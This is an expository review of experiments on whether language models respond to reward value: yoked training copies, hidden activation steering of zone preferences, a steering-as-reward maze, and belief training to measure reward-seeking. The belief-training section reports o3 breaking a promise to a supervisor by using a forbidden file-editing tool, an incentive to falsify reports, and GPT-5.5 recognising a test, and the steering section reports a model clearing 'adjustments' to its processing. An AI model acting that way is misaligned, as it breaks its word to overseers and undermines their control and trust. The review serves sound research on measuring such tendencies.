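### What a reward of zero teaches

Experimenters can give two models different histories of reward while keeping the text they read the same. Schulz did this in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) with pairs of copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model. Each copy played a game in which it answered A or B twice. In each pair, one copy had a 90% chance of a reward after answering B then A, and a 10% chance after any other sequence. Its twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Psychologists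 call such a twin yoked, after experiments in which one animal could end an electric shock and its partner received shocks of the same length with no control over them.

Schulz then cleared the prompt and reset the training software, keeping only the weights, and trained both copies on a new version of the game. The copies that had controlled their rewards learned faster in all eight pairs, and their expected reward was 4.02 percentage points higher on average.

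However, the copies with control had also practised different answers from their twins. They answered "B, then A" in 4,039 of 4,096 games, compared with 634 for the twins. Schulz trained further copies just to reproduce the answers of the copies with control. These gained 3.35 points over copies that had learned nothing from rewards, while the copies with control gained 3.81. Practice alone could therefore explain much of the advantage.

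In a second experiment, Schulz wrote all the answers in advance. Both copies in a pair trained on the same answers in the same order and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards consistently followed "B, then A". That copy learned a different task faster in all 16 pairs, by an average of 8.67 points.

Schulz measured how fast models learn, not directly whether they respond to a loss of value. But the design of the second experiment could help devaluation tests rule out practice and copying as explanations. Two agents could train on equally many sorting commands and receive equally many vouchers, but only one would receive its vouchers for sorting. If only that agent kept sorting after devaluation, neither practice nor copying could be the reason. Schulz and Scheuber point out that this experiment also lacked a copy of the model that was only told about the training,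 so a written account of the same history might have had a similar effect.

Devaluing the vouchers is harder than giving them value. In his first experiment, Schulz compared each game's reward, after subtracting a small cost for some answers, with the average for the other seven games in its batch:

change in the tendency to repeat an answer ∝ reward − average reward of the other seven

Suppose an experimenter trains the warehouse agent this way, in batches of four episodes of sorting and four of counting stock. If she sets every reward to zero, every difference is zero, and the training changes nothing. If counting still earns a reward of 1 and sorting earns 0, each sorting episode scores 0 − 4/7, or about −0.57, and each counting episode scores 1 − 3/7, or about +0.57. Training then makes sorting less likely, but it would do so even if the agent had never learned what the vouchers were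 for, because it acts directly on sorting.

Other training methods compare a reward with what the agent used to earn, so even if every reward were zero, they would make the agent less likely to repeat whatever it was doing at the time. Experimenters avoid the same problem with rats by devaluing the food away from the lever, so that the rats don't press it for spoiled pellets.

The equivalent in the warehouse is a phase set entirely in the supply shop. Each episode starts with the agent at the counter, holding vouchers of both colours. Red vouchers buy the same things as before, but blue ones now buy nothing, so training teaches the agent to stop offering blue ones. The agent never sorts a parcel during this phase. If it sorts less when it returns to the warehouse, it may have combined what it learned at the counter with what it already knew about sorting.

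The result could have other causes, because the agent uses the same weights in both places. Training might have taught it to avoid anything called "blue", which would be a new lexical cue, or made it worse at its work in general. A twin agent whose red vouchers fail at the counter would help control for general damage, since both agents get the same amount of training. The experimenter can then compare the two jobs across the two agents, just as Adams and Dickinson compared two foods. To check for an aversion to the word, she could add a job that involves blue crates but earns no vouchers.

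### Making one of two zones pleasant

Activation steering changes a model without retraining it, by adding a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal activity while it processes text. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) used steering to make one of two meaningless places more or less attractive without changing any visible words.

The researchers built the vector from short first-person passages about pleasant states such as relief and unpleasant ones such as dread. They averaged each model's internal activity over each kind of passage, subtracted the unpleasant average from the pleasant one, and removed the main ways in which activity also varied on neutral text. Adding the resulting vector should push the model towards pleasant states, and subtracting it should do the opposite.

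In Berg and Kaiser's first experiment, a model read "You are now in Zone N1" or "You are now in Zone W6" and wrote a few sentences about its experience there. It visited each zone six times. They steered the model during visits to one zone but not the other, then switched the steering off and asked which zone it would like to continue in. Positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone. But it also made the model's descriptions of that zone more cheerful, and the model could read those descriptions when it chose.

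A model caches intermediate results for the text it has processed and uses them to generate what comes next. Berg and Kaiser had the model process the same descriptions again without steering, producing a second cache for identical text. The cheerful or gloomy words influenced the choice on their own, but the cache from the steered run had an additional effect. Steering of the same strength in random directions had much smaller effects, centred near zero.

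The second experiment removed the difference in wording altogether:

1. The model wrote all twelve descriptions with steering off.
2. Berg and Kaiser fed the finished text through the model again, and steered it only during the turns about one randomly chosen zone.
3. They switched the steering off and asked the model to choose.
4. They compared this choice with the one it made when it had processed the same text without any steering.

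They measured preference with a choice margin, in which S is the steered zone and U is the other one:

m = log p(S) − log p(U)

The effect of the hidden steering is the margin with steering minus the margin without. In a session that Berg and Kaiser print in full, the margin rose from 1.78 to 3.53, so the steered zone went from being about 6 times as likely as the other to about 34 times as likely. The model would have named that zone in either case, so the steering strengthened an existing preference here. Across 160 sessions with OLMo-2-32B, an open-weight model, the margin rose steadily as the steering became more positive.

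To check whether steering just made a model more likely to repeat the name of the steered zone, Berg and Kaiser also asked which zone the model would rather avoid. The effect reversed, as it should if steering alters how attractive the zone is. The effect also appeared when each visit consisted only of the zone's name and an empty reply. In the five models with a clear effect, vectors for indoor or outdoor, large or small, and fast or slow had less influence than the vector for pleasantness.

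The other two models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, showed no robust effect on the question about where to continue. When Berg and Kaiser combined both questions, the pleasantness vector had a larger effect in all seven models than any of 24 random vectors. But in Qwen3-32B the effect came entirely from the question about what to avoid, and in Gemma-3-27B it shrank at the strongest doses. Gemma also tended to avoid a zone after any steering, so it would be a poor subject for a devaluation test because any disturbance would look like a loss of value.

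The effect was almost absent in the base version of OLMo-2-32B, which had learned only to predict text. It grew when the model trained on example replies, and grew most during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Berg and Kaiser made this comparison using descriptions that the finished model had written under steering. Even openly pleasant or unpleasant wording had little effect on the base model, so it may have been bad at acting on what it read. The vectors from the different stages of training were nearly identical, which suggests that later training taught the model to use a distinction it already had.

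### What the hidden vector carries

The visible text was the same in every condition, so no order, alarming word, or guess about the experimenter based on the text can explain these choices. But the vector came from emotional writing, and Schulz and Scheuber warn that such a vector still carries a description even though it enters the model as a change in activity. Steering during the visits to Zone N1 may have roughly the same effect as adding a sentence that says Zone N1 is horrible.

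Some of Berg and Kaiser's other results fit this interpretation. When they rewrote the visits so that Maya went to the zones instead of the model, steering her visits changed the model's own choice about as much as steering the model's visits had, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08 in three models. Steering also changed the model's prediction of what Sam would choose, although Sam had never been to either zone. The hidden signal seems to mark the zone as good or bad for everyone, much as a written review would.

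Berg and Kaiser also gave OLMo-2-32B a tool that cleared any "adjustment" to its processing. The model used it on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, 21% under weaker negative steering, about 7% with random vectors, and 4% to 5% with positive steering. The text was not fixed in this experiment, so the model may have been responding to what it had written under steering. No other model took this test.

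The main limitation here is that no model had learned to do a job whose outcome was reaching a particular zone, such as Zone W6. The experiments therefore show that hidden steering can change a preference, but not that the changed preference carries over to an action.

The warehouse task could supply the missing step. The agent would first learn to earn blue vouchers by sorting and red ones by counting stock. It would then read a neutral inventory with one passage about each colour of voucher, and the experimenter would apply negative steering only during the blue passage. The agent would then choose between the two jobs with steering off. Later text does not change what these models have stored about earlier text, so their record of the sorting rounds would be intact. If the agent switched from sorting to counting, it would probably have connected the lower value of blue vouchers with the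 job that earns them. The experiment would again need random vectors and a job with blue crates as controls.

### A maze without written feedback

*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes a proposal that uses steering as the only reward. It builds on a maze devised by Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, in which a language model moved between tiles marked with emojis. One emoji brought a reward, another a penalty, and the rest a very small penalty. After training a model on the maze, they found a direction in its internal activity that separated success from failure. Steering along this direction also affected models that had never seen the maze, for example by changing how often they interrupted their own reasoning to start again.

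In Williams's version, a model new to the maze explores it without receiving a score, comment or further training. After each choice, the experimenter steers the model's activity in the positive direction for a good tile and the negative direction for a bad one. She then stops steering and checks whether the model seeks the good tiles. Next she reverses the steering, so that the formerly good tiles bring negative activity, and tests the model again without steering. If the model learns from the internal signal as a reward, its preferences should reverse too.

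Williams had not run this experiment. The steering direction has an advantage over Berg and Kaiser's because it came from success and failure in a task rather than from passages about feelings. But it might still encode something like the description "this is going badly". Han and colleagues' vectors also made models write in a more positive or negative tone.

As a devaluation test, the reversal has the same flaw as retraining an agent on sorting. The model receives the new signal as soon as it moves to a tile, so a simple agent that stores one number for each move could learn from it without knowing where the move leads. To turn the reversal into devaluation, the experimenter could show the model the emojis outside the maze and apply the new steering there. Back in the maze, the model would have to combine each emoji's new value with what it knew about which moves lead to that emoji. Its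 first move would be the most informative, because it would not yet have received any further feedback.

### Opposite beliefs about the grader

An experimenter can also train a new belief into a model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI had a language model write thousands of memos, news articles and other documents set in a world where some invented claim was true. They then trained the model under study on these documents. Most of the claims were about what a grader, OpenAI's leadership or users wanted from a model.

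The claims were left out of the prompt for two reasons. Many were implausible, such as the claim that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular kind of loop in code, and a model would probably not believe them if it read them in a prompt. A capable model might also recognise a claim as part of a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code that users preferred.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that rewarded only capabilities. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its work. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another had learned the reverse.

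| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This resembles devaluation in that the value of finishing the task changed while the prompt stayed the same. Finishing earned the grader's approval in one copy's world but not in the other's, and the late version's behaviour changed accordingly. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, produced a similar pattern.

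The researchers reversed both beliefs at once because changing only one had failed. In early trials, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents saying that European law favors a certain style of code. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to follow the law, and adopted the style. The researchers call this belief transfer, because a belief about one party's wishes became a belief about another's. It is another case of the implied request. Similarly, an agent trained on documents saying that shops no longer take blue vouchers may conclude that its employer no longer wants it to earn them.

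Setting the two beliefs against each other prevents this, but the result then measures only which one matters more. Suppose the grader's wishes shift the log odds of breaking the promise up or down by g, and the leadership's wishes shift them by l. When the grader wants the task finished, the log odds are a + g − l, where a is the model's general tendency to break the promise. In the reverse case they are a − g + l. The difference is

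(a + g − l) − (a − g + l) = 2(g − l)

A model that gives strong and equal weight to both parties will therefore score zero, just like one that gives weight to neither. This is fine for a study of whose wishes the model follows, but a devaluation test has to measure the response to value by itself. The experimenter would need four trained copies, one for each combination of voucher value and employer's wish, as in the crossed design. She could then compare good and worthless vouchers while keeping the employer's wishes the same.

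A model trained to hold a belief may also write that belief into its own context. In one published example, the late version of o3 wrote in its reasoning that "there is a doc snippet" about what the leadership wanted, although the prompt contained no such snippet. The model was recalling its training documents, and it could then react to what it had written as it would to any other text. In other settings, models often failed to recall the new belief at all. An agent that kept sorting might therefore have forgotten that the vouchers were worthless, so questioning a separate copy would still be useful.

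The researchers also tested their method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it suggested that the version trained to please users slightly favoured graders. The researchers think this version had learned its aim less well than the others. An experimenter could check a devaluation test in the same way, by training one agent to want vouchers and another to obey hints, then seeing whether the test distinguishes them before using it on an agent whose aims are unknown.

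### Orders, words and guesses

The methods differ in which of the three rival readings they exclude.

| Method | Implied order | Lexical cue | Guess about the experimenter | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a reward to zero by further training | None in the text | None in the text, but training may create one | Same text for both groups | Training can teach the agent not to respond, whatever it knows about the outcome |
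| Training yoked copies | None in the text | None in the text | Same text for both groups | Creates different histories but devalues nothing |
| Steering over fixed text | None in the text | No visible word, but the vector may carry its meaning | Same text for both groups | No learned action leads to the outcome |
| Reversing the steering in a maze | None in the text | No visible word, but the vector may carry its meaning | Same text for both groups | New feedback follows the moves themselves |
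| Training contrasting beliefs | A belief can imply a request | None in the prompt, but the model may write it | Less likely to arise from the prompt | Shows which belief matters more, and the model may fail to recall either |

When both groups read identical text, they make the same guess about what the experimenter wants, but that guess can still affect the results. An agent that thinks the warehouse is a test of obedience may do every job, whether or not it has learned that blue vouchers are worthless. Both groups would then sort at the same high rate, which would hide any effect of value. Hidden changes are therefore more useful for showing that an agent responds to value than for showing that it doesn't. Offering a choice between two jobs that the experimenter would welcome equally also helps, because neither choice makes the agent look more diligent.
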